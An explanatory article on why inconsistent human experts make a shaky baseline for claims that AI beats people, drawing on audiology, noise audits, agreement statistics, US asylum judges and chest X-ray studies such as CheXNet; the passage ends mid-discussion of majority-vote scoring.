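# Inconsistent human experts as the baseline for claims that AI outperforms people

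## What an AI-human comparison consists of and how expert disagreement is measured

Researchers often evaluate an AI system by comparing it with people who do the same work for a living. They give both sides the same cases, score the answers and report which side did better. When the work calls for judgment, professionals often reach different conclusions about the same case, so there is no single human level for the AI to pass. If nobody can look up the right answer, researchers usually score both sides against answers from members of the same profession.

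Li, Mo and colleagues (September 2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, built a consultation system on OpenAI's language model GPT-5 and tested it on 58 simulated cases in which a second language model played the patient. Seventeen practising audiologists, who diagnose and treat hearing problems, held the same consultations by text, one audiologist per case. Four audiologists then graded the transcripts on a 21-item form, two graders to a transcript, without knowing which came from the AI. On a five-point scale, the AI averaged 4.30 and the humans 2.96, and the AI scored higher in all 58 cases.

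A comparison like this has four parts. The cases are the problems given to both the AI and the experts, which Li and colleagues wrote from published teaching material. The reference standard is the set of answers a study uses for scoring. It is often a label for each case, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", but for open-ended tasks such as consultations, the graders' marks serve as the standard. The comparators are the human experts whose performance researchers compare with the AI's, here the seventeen audiologists. The summary statistic in this study is an average lead of 1.35 points. The human baseline is the figure that summarises human performance, here 2.96.

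Graders and labelling panels supply the reference standard, which can differ from ground truth, the correct answer to a case whether or not anyone can find it out. Graders and panels can be wrong or disagree with each other, which is one way expert disagreement affects the result. In Li and colleagues' study, the AI's lead over the humans was 0.64 points when scored by one of the four graders and 2.34 when scored by another. The grader behind the larger figure had marked only Chinese-language transcripts, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the grader and how much from the transcripts. All four graders put the AI ahead, so the direction of the result seems reliable, but the size of the lead varied considerably between graders.

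Differences between experts also affect the comparison through the audiologists. Only one audiologist handled each case, and a colleague might have handled it better or worse. One human consultation per case isn't enough to estimate how much better or worse.

Sometimes the same experts set the reference standard and are compared with the AI. Weber, Terslev and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence model compared with multiple human experts*, asked five rheumatologists (specialists in joint disease) to grade ultrasound images of hand joints from 0 to 3. The panel's majority grade was the reference standard for part of the analysis, and the same five people were the comparators. Although all five teach the technique, one gave the lowest grade for thickening of the joint lining to 67% of the 1,280 images and another gave it to 25%, so a different panel would have produced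 a different reference standard.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, worked out how expert disagreement affects scores. Suppose the reference standard is a majority vote, and each expert has a probability p of agreeing with the majority on a given case. Another expert from the same profession can then expect an accuracy of only p. On cases where a panel of five split three to two, p is about 60%, while a coin flip gets 50%. The radiologists in their data scored 63% on such cases. On a test full of contested cases, experts, novices and AI therefore tend to get similar scores, and an AI can look as good as a specialist because nobody could have scored much higher.

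### Noise and bias

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, explains it with the example of five friends who each fire one shot from the same rifle. The team is biased if the shots land close together but off to one side of the bull's-eye, and noisy if they land all over the target. In professional work, bias is an average error in one direction, shared across judgments, and noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case.

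The two add up in a simple identity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the judgments and the right answer. It equals the square of the bias, which is the average signed error, plus the square of the noise, which is the standard deviation of the judgments. Say four underwriters, the insurance staff who set premiums, price the same policy, and the right premium is $10,000. Two quote $11,000 and two quote $15,000. Their errors, in thousands of dollars, are 1, 1, 5 and 5, so the mean squared error is 13. The bias is 3, the average of those errors. The noise is 2, because the quotes average $13,000 and each is $2,000 from that average. The squares of the bias and noise, 9 and 4, add up to 13. If all four had quoted $13,000, the bias would be the same, but the mean squared error would fall to 9.

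If the right premium were $12,000 instead, the bias would shrink from 3 to 1, but the noise would still be 2, because the calculation uses only the four quotes. Noise therefore matters a great deal for work that nobody can check, because researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers, which they can't do with bias. In an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman said he suspected that noise is the larger source of error in many situations.

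Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein split noise into three components, whose squares add up to the square of the total. Level noise arises because some experts are stricter on average than others. In yes-or-no work, it usually takes the form of different thresholds, the levels of suspicion at which experts say yes. Pattern noise arises because experts rank or weigh particular cases differently. For example, two judges may hand out equally long sentences on average, but one is harder on burglars and the other on drunk drivers. Occasion noise is variation in one expert's judgments of the same case at different times, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days (an example from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*). This variation can be large. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite earlier work in which pathologists' ratings of the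 same biopsy at two points in time correlated at only 0.61. Software experts' estimates of the time needed for the same task differed by 71% between occasions.

### The noise audit

A noise audit measures how much members of a profession disagree. Many people who do interchangeable work independently judge the same realistic cases and give each one a number, and the auditor then looks at how much the numbers vary. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the audit found a difference of about 55%.

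Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, ran an audit with 49 Norwegian child welfare workers. Each worker read ten fictitious but realistic case descriptions and rated the child's care from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care), after being asked not to discuss the cases with colleagues. Total noise was the variance of the ratings for each case, averaged over the ten cases. Level noise was the variance of the workers' average ratings across all ten cases, and it made up about a quarter of the total. The rest is pattern noise mixed with occasion noise, since each worker gave each case this rating only once. Separating the two requires having the workers rate the same cases again later. The quarter is probably a little high, because with only ten cases per worker, some pattern noise remains in the averages.

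Audits work just as well on groups. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. The experiments could measure this disagreement even though nobody has an answer key for which papers deserved a place.

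### Agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Most studies of AI systems report inter-rater reliability rather than noise in these terms. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different experts give the same cases the same ratings, and several statistics measure it.

Raw agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases on which two experts give the same answer. It can be misleadingly high when most cases are easy. For example, if most of 100 cases are plainly negative, two readers can agree on most of them even if they often disagree on the difficult ones.

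| | Reader B says yes | Reader B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A says yes | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Reader A says no | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 90 cases out of 100. But each of them says no 93% of the time, and two people who said no that often at random would agree on most cases too. Cohen's kappa is the agreement that remains after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

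kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two readers agree on 90 of 100 cases and each says yes to 7. By chance, both would say yes in 0.07 × 0.07 of cases and no in 0.93 × 0.93, a total of 0.87. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If they had agreed on 45 yeses and 45 noes and split on the other ten, raw agreement would still have been 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80.

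Kim and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked scientists to rate individual criticisms from peer reviews, some written by humans and some by AI systems. A second scientist also rated 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28, and on whether the evidence for it was sufficient 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.12. Nearly all the ratings were positive, so chance agreement was very high. Kim and colleagues therefore preferred Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.82 for correctness and 0.86 for evidence. For the two readers in the table above, AC1 is about 0.89.

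The same readers can therefore score 0.23 or 0.89, and both figures are correct. Which is more useful depends on the experts' task. If they need to find rare positive cases, the low figure is more informative, because only two of the twelve cases flagged by at least one reader were flagged by both. If the question is how often a second opinion would change the answer, 90% agreement is the better guide. A paper that gives only one of these figures leaves out information its audience needs.

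For yes-or-no answers and other categories, kappa or a relative of it will do. A weighted kappa gives partial credit when experts miss each other by one grade on an ordered scale (Weber and colleagues used one for their ultrasound grades), and Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters and with gaps in the data. For scores on a continuous scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of all the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the cases:

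intraclass correlation = case variance / (case variance + level noise² + pattern noise²)

This version penalises differences in strictness between raters as well as differences in how they rank cases, and its pattern noise again includes occasion noise. Li and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.57 for a single grader of audiology consultations, so about 43% of the variance in a grader's marks came from the grading rather than the consultations. Averaging two graders' marks halves the noise variance without changing the variance between consultations, which raises the correlation to 0.73. Studies use panels because averaging is a simple way to reduce noise.

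An intraclass correlation also tends to be higher when the cases differ more. Li and colleagues calculated theirs over the AI and human transcripts together, and the two groups' average marks were more than a point apart. Going by the published averages and standard deviations, that gap accounts for roughly three-fifths of the variance in the averaged marks. If the graders had graded only the human consultations, the correlation would probably have been below 0.57.

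None of these statistics can detect a shared bias, because experts who all make the same mistake agree perfectly. For example, the audiology study used a 21-item form that Li and colleagues had also used to develop the AI and that the human audiologists never saw. If the form gives points for habits that matter little to patients, better agreement among the graders would not have revealed that.

### Error and reasonable disagreement

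A low kappa does not explain why experts differ. One of them may have made an error by overlooking something, but other disagreements are harder to classify. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses plasma cells, blood cells whose share in the bone marrow helps doctors decide whether a patient has myeloma, a blood cancer. The cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that the profession has never fully written down. Ambiguous wording can cause similar disagreements. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems report the news, experts judging whether claims were factually correct had an agreement of only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha. One claim was that "most states"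 openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and judging it requires deciding how many governments must say so, and how plainly.

Other cases have a definite answer that the available evidence does not reveal. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) concerns photographs of skin lesions that several neural networks had all misclassified. Dermatologists also did badly on these photographs, and agreed with one another much less than on a control set. They recognised none of the basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer, among the difficult images. The most likely explanation is that the photographs do not show enough for a correct diagnosis.

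Researchers must decide how to handle such disagreements before they can score anyone. The *NewsBench* team had senior experts settle, or adjudicate, the disputed labels. This produces a single answer key, but Elangovan and colleagues warn against treating it as certain, since an adjudicator is one more expert and a different one might have decided otherwise. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, two oncologists labelled 50 cases independently, and the researchers reported their disagreements without resolving them. This represents hard cases more honestly, but it leaves no single correct label for scoring an AI's answers to them.

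Kahneman defined noise as *unwanted* variation, and he exempted film critics from it. An insurer or agency that wants its staff to judge cases consistently has reason to count most of the variation among them as unwanted. Whether that variation is always error is a separate, disputed question.

### Three ways ground truth can be missing

How much damage disagreement does to a comparison depends on what anyone can learn about the right answers.

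In some work, no outcome ever shows whether a decision was right. An asylum judge decides whether a person would face persecution at home, and if the person stays, no later event shows whether the judge was right. Peer review is much the same. Researchers can measure how inconsistent such decisions are, but they can build a reference standard only from further opinions.

Radiology is different because a right answer exists, and doctors could often find it by taking a tissue sample or waiting a year for another scan. They seldom do this for patients whose images look normal, so studies often rely on other radiologists' readings instead. The cases with a firmer answer are mostly those that already looked suspicious to somebody.

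In child welfare, researchers can observe outcomes for only some families. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes appear in the records only when a human made a particular decision. A screener who decides that a call about a child needs no investigation also makes it less likely that anyone will find evidence against that decision. If an AI would have sent an investigator to that family, there may be no outcome to show that it was right. The records are also imperfect, as Nordmo and colleagues point out, because people conceal domestic abuse and crimes go unreported. Researchers therefore have only a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for what they want to know.

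## Asylum judges: decisions that nothing can check

The United States grants asylum to people with a well-founded fear of persecution at home because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An official deciding a claim has to judge whether the applicant's story is true and, if so, whether it meets that test. The Supreme Court has indicated that a fear of future persecution can be well founded when the chance of it is perhaps one in ten.

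Because the bar for asylum is low, later events are a poor guide to whether the official was right, even when the applicant goes back. If a rejected applicant returns and comes to no harm, the denial may still have been a mistake, since nine in ten people who face a 10% risk are unharmed. Harm after a return is stronger evidence. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) mentions a torture survivor who lost at every level of the American system, had to return to Africa and was nearly murdered there. But a handful of such cases can't show how accurate thousands of decisions were, and no similar evidence ever reveals a mistaken grant.

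### Refugee Roulette

Ramji-Nogales and fellow law professors collected government records from all four levels of the asylum system. Asylum officers interview people who apply on their own initiative, and refer most of the claims they don't approve to immigration judges. The judges hear those claims afresh, along with claims from people who apply after the authorities have started to deport them. Applicants who lose there can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and then to a federal court of appeals, which can send the case back to the Board.

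| Level | Decisions studied | Example of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum officers | 133,000 by 884 officers over seven years | Chinese applicants in one office: officers granted 0% to 68% |
| Immigration judges | 140,000 by 225 judges over four and a half years | Colombian applicants in Miami: judges granted 5% to 88% |
| Board of Immigration Appeals | 126,000 over six years | Applicants won 37% of appeals in fiscal 2001 and 11% in fiscal 2005 |
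| Courts of appeals | 4,215 in 2004 and 2005 | Cases sent back to the Board: 1.9% in one circuit, 36.1% in another |

For officers and judges, the study looked mainly at claims from countries with at least 500 claims a year and a national grant rate of at least 30%. It mostly compared officials with colleagues in the same office, where clerks assign cases more or less at random. It counted an official as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office average. In an office that grants 40% of claims, that means below 20% or above 60%.

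By this measure, 2% of the officers in one regional office were outliers, compared with 51% in another. The measure is less likely to flag officers in offices with high grant rates, because the band around a high average is wider. The first office granted 62% of claims, so an officer there had to grant more than 93% to be an outlier on the high side. The second granted 26%, so a rate of 40% was enough. But in two offices with similar averages, 35% and 38%, the shares of outliers were 6% and 35%, so the measure alone does not explain the differences in consistency.

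Luck also plays a part when officers have few cases. In the office that granted 15% of Chinese claims, officers needed at least 25 cases to be included. An officer of average leniency with only 25 cases would land outside the band by chance about a quarter of the time, but 31 of the 52 officers fell outside it. One of them had decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none, which chance does not explain.

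The judges differed at least as much. In New York, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Albanian applicants, and another in the same suite of offices granted it to 96%. In San Francisco, grant rates for Indian applicants ranged from 3% to 84%. Female judges granted 53.8% of claims and male judges 37.3%. Judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted fewer claims the longer they had worked there.

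Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not conclude that the outliers were wrong, since a judge with an unusually high grant rate might be the fair one on a court of overly strict colleagues. They opposed quotas partly because nobody knows what the right percentage would be. Some legal scholars go further and argue that some unequal justice must be tolerated to keep judges independent.

The Board's record suggests that appeals can't show which asylum decisions were correct. Applicants' success rate there fell from 37% to 13% within a year, after the Attorney General had let single members affirm asylum denials without a written opinion and moved to cut the Board's membership, removing several of the members who disagreed with him most. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues saw no way to tell which rate was closer to justice. The federal circuits, which review the Board's decisions, disagreed even about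 applicants from the same 15 countries.

A second hearing before an immigration judge doesn't settle whether the asylum officer decided correctly, either. In fiscal 2022, immigration judges granted asylum in 76% of the cases that asylum officers had rejected, according to LexisNexis' *Speeding Up the Asylum Process Leads to Mixed Results*. Some of that gap is disagreement about the same facts, but some probably comes from new evidence and from lawyers. Nobody rehears the claims that officers approve.

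### What the gap between two judges proves

Asylum grant rates still vary widely between judges in the same court. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a nonprofit research organisation, publishes a report on every immigration judge who has decided at least 100 asylum claims in the past six years. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) gives a range of 4.8% to 97.1% for judges in the San Francisco court and 2.6% to 92.4% for those in New York.

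If clerks assign cases at random, and each judge has decided enough of them, the judges in one court have received roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims. Two of them can then be treated as if they had decided the same pile. Take the Miami judges who granted 5% and 88% of Colombian claims, and imagine that both decide the same 100 claims. The strict judge grants 5 and the lenient one 88. Even if the lenient judge would also have granted all 5 of the strict judge's, that leaves 83 people who win before one and lose before the other. If the strict judge's 5 were all among the lenient judge's 12 denials, the number would be 93. So the gap between the grant rates is the smallest possible share of cases they would decide differently:

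share decided differently ≥ | grant rate of judge A − grant rate of judge B |

For the two judges at the ends of the San Francisco range, the share is at least 92%. Because cases were assigned at random, this minimum can be calculated even though the records contain nothing about the merits of any claim.

The gap is only a minimum, though, and two judges with identical grant rates may disagree a great deal. If each grants 50 of the same 100 claims, the gap is zero whether they chose the same 50 or opposite halves. In the terms used earlier, a difference in grant rates picks up level noise and misses pattern noise. *Refugee Roulette* provides some evidence of pattern noise in one regional asylum office. Only 9% of officers there were outliers when Ramji-Nogales and colleagues pooled the high-grant countries, but 15 of 39 were outliers on Indian claims alone, with grant rates from 3% to 88%.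 Officers with similar average grant rates evidently held very different views about India, or about the honesty of Indian applicants. To measure disagreement in full, researchers would have to give the same files to several judges, as in a noise audit.

### Where the inference is weak

Comparisons between judges depend most on the assumption that cases are assigned randomly, which doesn't hold everywhere. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) notes that some judges now have specialised dockets, so their cases differ from their colleagues'. Detention matters too, so Ramji-Nogales and colleagues left out judges who mainly heard detained applicants when they compared judges in Miami and New York.

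Applicants' nationality and legal representation both have large effects on asylum decisions. In the *Refugee Roulette* data, immigration judges granted 45.6% of claims from applicants with a lawyer or other representative and 16.3% from those without. These factors distort comparisons between judges in the same court less than comparisons between courts, because random assignment should spread them evenly among a single court's judges. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, analysed more than 198,000 decisions in 19 courts for *U.S. Asylum System* (2008), adjusting for nationality, representation and seven other factors. In 14 of the courts, people who had applied on their own initiative were still at least four times as likely to win before the most lenient judge as before the strictest.

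A range such as 4.8% to 97.1% also describes only two judges, usually extreme ones. Large courts have wider ranges partly because they have more chances of including an unusual judge. San Francisco had 50 judges in TRAC's 2024 figures and New York had 79. The average gap over all pairs of judges would be a better summary, because two judges picked at random are less likely to disagree than the range suggests. Court size doesn't fully explain the ranges, since El Paso and Tucson had five judges each but ranges of 66 and 16 points.

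Change over time has become the most serious difficulty in comparing judges. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted 5.5% of claims in June 2026, down from more than half at one point during the Biden administration. Its judge-by-judge figures pool all decisions from October 2020 to June 2026. Two judges who are equally strict in any given month could therefore have pooled rates 40 points apart if one worked mostly in 2021 and 2022 and the other mostly in 2026.

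TRAC's *Judge Samantha Begovich* (2026) reports that this San Francisco judge denied 77.9% of 136 asylum claims, while the court as a whole denied 28.4%. Chance could shift a rate based on 136 decisions by about seven points, so it doesn't explain the gap of almost 50 points. How much of the gap reflects the judge's own strictness depends partly on when the judge decided those claims. Another San Francisco judge denied 48.8% of 1,166 claims, according to TRAC.

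The bench has also changed. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 had served before Donald Trump returned to office. The departures were not random. *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court* (Cottrell, 2025) reported that 11 of the 12 San Francisco judges fired that year had grant rates above 90%. TRAC also followed 130 judges who decided cases in every year from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2026, and three-quarters of them denied a larger share in the last year than in the first, by an average of 33 percentage points.

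Judges agree more when nearly all of them deny nearly every claim. If two judges decide the same number of claims and together grant 5.5% of them, their grant rates can differ by at most 11 percentage points. The noise falls, but it remains unknown whether the decisions are any more accurate.

### What a model learns from past decisions

There are plenty of these decisions to train a model on. The immigration courts completed nearly 974,000 cases of all kinds in fiscal 2026, according to EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs them. Researchers usually train a model on the facts and outcomes of past cases, then test how often it correctly predicts the outcomes of cases it has not seen. The reference standard is therefore whatever the assigned judge decided.

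Suppose a court has two judges who hear equal numbers of similar cases, and one grants asylum in 90% of them and the other in 10%. A model that receives only the judge's name will predict a grant in all of the first judge's cases and a denial in all of the second's. It will be 90% accurate without any information about the applicants. A model that ignores the judge and can't tell the cases apart will be about 50% accurate, because half of the decisions are grants.

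Knowing more about the applicants does little to help a model predict the decisions. Suppose both judges rank the claims in the same order of strength but have different thresholds, so that one grants 10% and the other 90%. Both grant the strongest 10% and deny the weakest 10%, and the outcome of the other 80% depends on who hears them. A model that measures the strength of every claim perfectly but doesn't use the judge's name will predict the undisputed 20% correctly and half of the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. If the judges hear equal numbers of cases, the highest accuracy such a model can reach is 1 − D/2, where D is the share of cases they would decide differently. If their thresholds don't explain all their disagreements, D is larger at the same grant rates and the maximum accuracy is lower.

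Now suppose that the strongest half of the claims deserve asylum, and that some AI system decides every one of them correctly.

| | Agreement with past decisions | Agreement with ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only the judge's name | 90% | 50% |
| System that decides every claim correctly | 60% | 100% |

Measured against the court's records, the useless model scores 30 points higher than the second system. Each of the two judges is right in 60% of cases here, so the second system would be better than both, but its score would not show this. The records would also look the same if the strongest 90% of claims deserved asylum. The lenient judge would then be right every time, and the system that grants only half would be making mistakes.

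Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, predicted the outcomes of real asylum cases with about 80% accuracy when the cases opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, used many more facts about 492,903 hearings and reached 82%. Most of their model's predictive power came from characteristics of the judge and recent trends in rulings.

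The 80% figure does not by itself show that judges make up their minds before the hearing. Nationality is a legitimate clue, since some governments persecute more people than others. An accuracy figure also means little unless we know how accurate it would be to guess the same outcome every time. In June 2026, a program that answered "deny" to every claim would have been right 94% of the time, but a few years earlier it would have been right less than half the time.

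Raman, Vera and Manna (2022), in *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, tried to measure how much of the variation in decisions comes from factors that should be irrelevant. They analysed nearly six million immigration court proceedings and built two scores, one for partisanship and one for how consistently judges decide compared with their peers. Together the scores explained 58.5% of the variability in decisions. The researchers concluded that outcomes depend mostly on the political climate and the individual judge, and less on the merits of the case.

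The direction of that finding fits the evidence from random assignment, but the percentage is harder to interpret. Court data of this kind contain no measure of how strong a claim was, a gap that GAO also reported in its own analysis. The law, conditions abroad and the countries people flee from change over time along with the political climate, so a partisanship score can reflect changes that are relevant to a claim. The unexplained 41.5% also includes pattern noise and occasion noise, so it is not the share that merit decides.

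Older evidence on whether judges' votes vary with the appointing president's party is mixed. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Republican and Democratic appointees to the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit both voted to send cases back 12% of the time. In the Sixth Circuit, Republican appointees did so 9.3% of the time and Democratic appointees 14.6%. The swing since 2025 is far larger than the gap in either circuit.

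Judges' names help predict rulings in other courts too, but not always because the judges differ. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, predicted whether the court would find a violation. Models that used the text of the case were right about 75% of the time on average, and a model that used only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But that court doesn't assign judges at random. The judge from the accused country normally sits on the case, so a surname often reveals which government is the defendant, and some governments lose more often than others. Without random assignment, a model's accuracy with judges' names can't be used to measure noise.

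In all of these studies, accuracy is the share of decisions in which the model gave the same answer as the judge or panel that had the case. That is useful to a lawyer estimating a client's chances, or to an auditor looking for courts where the outcome depends too much on which judge hears the case. It can't measure the share of applicants who received the right answer. Beating a human on this measure also means little. In the example with two judges, either judge would match the other's decisions at most 20% of the time, and a model that had learned both their habits would score 70 points higher simply by imitating whichever one had the case.

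Training on judges' written reasons instead of bare outcomes would give a model more information about the merits of each claim, but it would also skew the training data toward appealed cases. Many immigration judges give their decisions orally, and no transcript exists unless somebody appeals (Bookey and Henderson, 2025). Researchers can avoid training on past decisions by putting cases to a general-purpose language model, as one experiment did when it compared GPT-4o with federal judges. To score the model's answers on asylum claims, however, they would still need someone to say which claims deserved to succeed.

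## Radiologists: scoring an AI against the opinions of other radiologists

A further test could usually confirm the correct reading of a chest X-ray, but studies often score an AI against the majority opinion of several radiologists instead. The AI's score then depends on how accurately those radiologists read X-rays and how often they agree.

### How far radiologists agree

Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, collected readings of chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. The readers described the images aloud, and the team extracted the findings from the transcripts. Two or more people, usually exactly two, independently read each of 22,712 images.

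*Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study of 240 X-rays from a Kenyan hospital. A Kenyan radiologist, an American radiologist and a pair of American lung physicians working together each filled in the same form. Both teams calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers.

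| Finding | What it means | Kappa, Sharma and colleagues | Kappa, Navuluri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Air between the lung and the chest wall | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid around the lung | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Consolidation | Air spaces filled with fluid or pus | 0.61 | – |
| Lung opacity | Any abnormally white area in the lung | 0.44 | – |
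| Pneumonia | Infection of the lung | 0.30 | – |
| Pleural other | Scarring, thickening and other changes to the lung's lining | 0.23 | – |
| Adenopathy | Swollen lymph nodes | – | 0.16 |

Kappa depends on the readers, the images and the questions as well as on the finding. Navuluri's readers worked from tablet photographs of the X-rays, and for many findings they could answer "possible", which gave them an extra way to disagree. These conditions probably explain some of the gap between the two columns.

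Within each study, agreement was much better for some findings than for others. Sharma and colleagues think this is mainly because some labels are badly defined. "Pleural other", for example, covers several conditions that radiologists normally name separately. Rarity doesn't explain its low kappa, because fractures were also rare but had a kappa of 0.70. Experience made less difference than the label. Kappa across all findings was 0.68 for second-year trainees and 0.79 for fully qualified radiologists.

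Pneumonia also poses a problem of definition. Gichoya and Borstelmann, in *Will the computer see you now?*, point out that doctors diagnose it from fever, cough and blood cultures as well as from images. On an X-ray, pus in the lung looks much like blood, other fluid or collapsed tissue. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) kept pneumonia as a label in *CheXpert*, their large public collection of chest X-rays, while acknowledging that it is a clinical diagnosis. In the hospital reports for those X-rays, possible pneumonia was more than three times as common as definite pneumonia.

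Even the kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax needs some caution. The readers mentioned only 55.4% of the pneumothoraces recorded in the original hospital reports, so they agreed with one another far better than with the radiologists who had first read the images. On a separate set of 300 images, the study reports a disagreement rate of 37.6% for pneumothorax, higher than for fluid in the lungs. That rate is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.92 unless the 300 images were unusually difficult or the team counted disagreement differently.

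### CheXNet and the four Stanford radiologists

A famous early claim that AI had overtaken radiologists was about pneumonia, one of the findings on which they agree least. Stanford announced in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017) that a program called CheXNet could diagnose the disease better than "expert radiologists working alone".

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a neural network on 98,637 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a public collection whose labels came from a program that searched radiologists' written reports for names of diseases. For the test, four Stanford radiologists independently labelled 420 other images from the collection. They had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one was a specialist in chest imaging. They saw a single frontal view of each patient, without medical history or earlier X-rays.

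Nobody checked which patients had pneumonia, so the four radiologists supplied the reference standard and were also the people the AI was compared with. In both of its comparisons, Rajpurkar's team avoided scoring any radiologist against a standard that included their own answer.

In one comparison, the team scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and CheXNet against the majority vote of every possible group of three in turn. CheXNet gives each image a probability of pneumonia, so its results depend on the threshold at which that probability counts as a yes. The team varied the threshold and plotted the share of pneumonia cases CheXNet caught against its rate of false alarms. All four radiologists' results fell below this curve.

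The other comparison produced the figures that people usually quote, and it used the F1 score. F1 combines the share of a reader's positive calls that the reference standard confirms with the share of the standard's positive cases that the reader finds:

F1 = 2 × shared positives / (reader's positives + standard's positives)

If two radiologists each flag 100 images and have 37 in common, the F1 between them is 0.37, whichever one counts as the standard. According to the project page of the Stanford ML Group, the team calculated each radiologist's F1 against each of the other three and against CheXNet, then averaged the four results. For CheXNet, it averaged the F1 against each of the four radiologists. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, a statistically significant difference.

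The radiologists' average of 0.387 thus includes their agreement with CheXNet itself. Because F1 is the same in both directions, the four scores between a radiologist and CheXNet average 0.435 whichever side is the standard. If r is the average F1 between two radiologists, then

0.387 = (3 × r + 0.435) / 4

and r is about 0.37. CheXNet agreed with the radiologists somewhat better than they agreed with one another. That is an interesting result, but it is different from diagnosing pneumonia more accurately, which the study had no means of measuring.

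The CheXNet paper drew a good deal of criticism. In January 2018, radiologists and programmers discussed it at an online journal club attended by most of the CheXNet team. Gichoya and Borstelmann, who wrote up the discussion, note that an earlier version of the paper had scored the radiologists unfairly. Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist and panelist, praised the Stanford team for correcting this. Even in the corrected version, the chest specialist's F1 was 0.442, slightly higher than CheXNet's, so the result depended partly on which radiologists took part.

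Oakden-Rayner had also looked at several hundred images from ChestX-ray14 and judged that the automatic labels were right about half the time, and the pneumonia label only 30% to 40% of the time. He later audited the collection in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). Labels marking a disease as present were mostly 10% to 30% less likely to be right than the collection's documentation had stated, according to AuntMinnie's *Study: Public image datasets may have QC issues*. These errors affected CheXNet's training but not its test, because the four radiologists had labelled the 420 test images afresh.

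The radiologists had to choose among 14 labels, and four of these (pneumonia, consolidation, infiltration and atelectasis, which is collapsed lung tissue) overlap so much that radiologists often use them interchangeably. Two radiologists could see the same white patch and lose points against each other because one called it pneumonia and the other consolidation. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that the test also left out the patient's history and the side view, which radiologists normally have. They cited evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view.

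Some writers still overstate the result. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* opens by stating that CheXNet detects pneumonia more accurately than "a panel of board-certified radiologists". The study compared CheXNet with individual radiologists and used the panel's votes as the answer key, so CheXNet could not have outperformed the panel.

### What a majority vote does to the scores

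An AI's score against the majority opinion of radiologists can differ from its real accuracy because the majority is sometimes wrong. Suppose three radiologists answer a yes-or-no question about every X-ray, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.8³, or 51.2%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%, so the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time.

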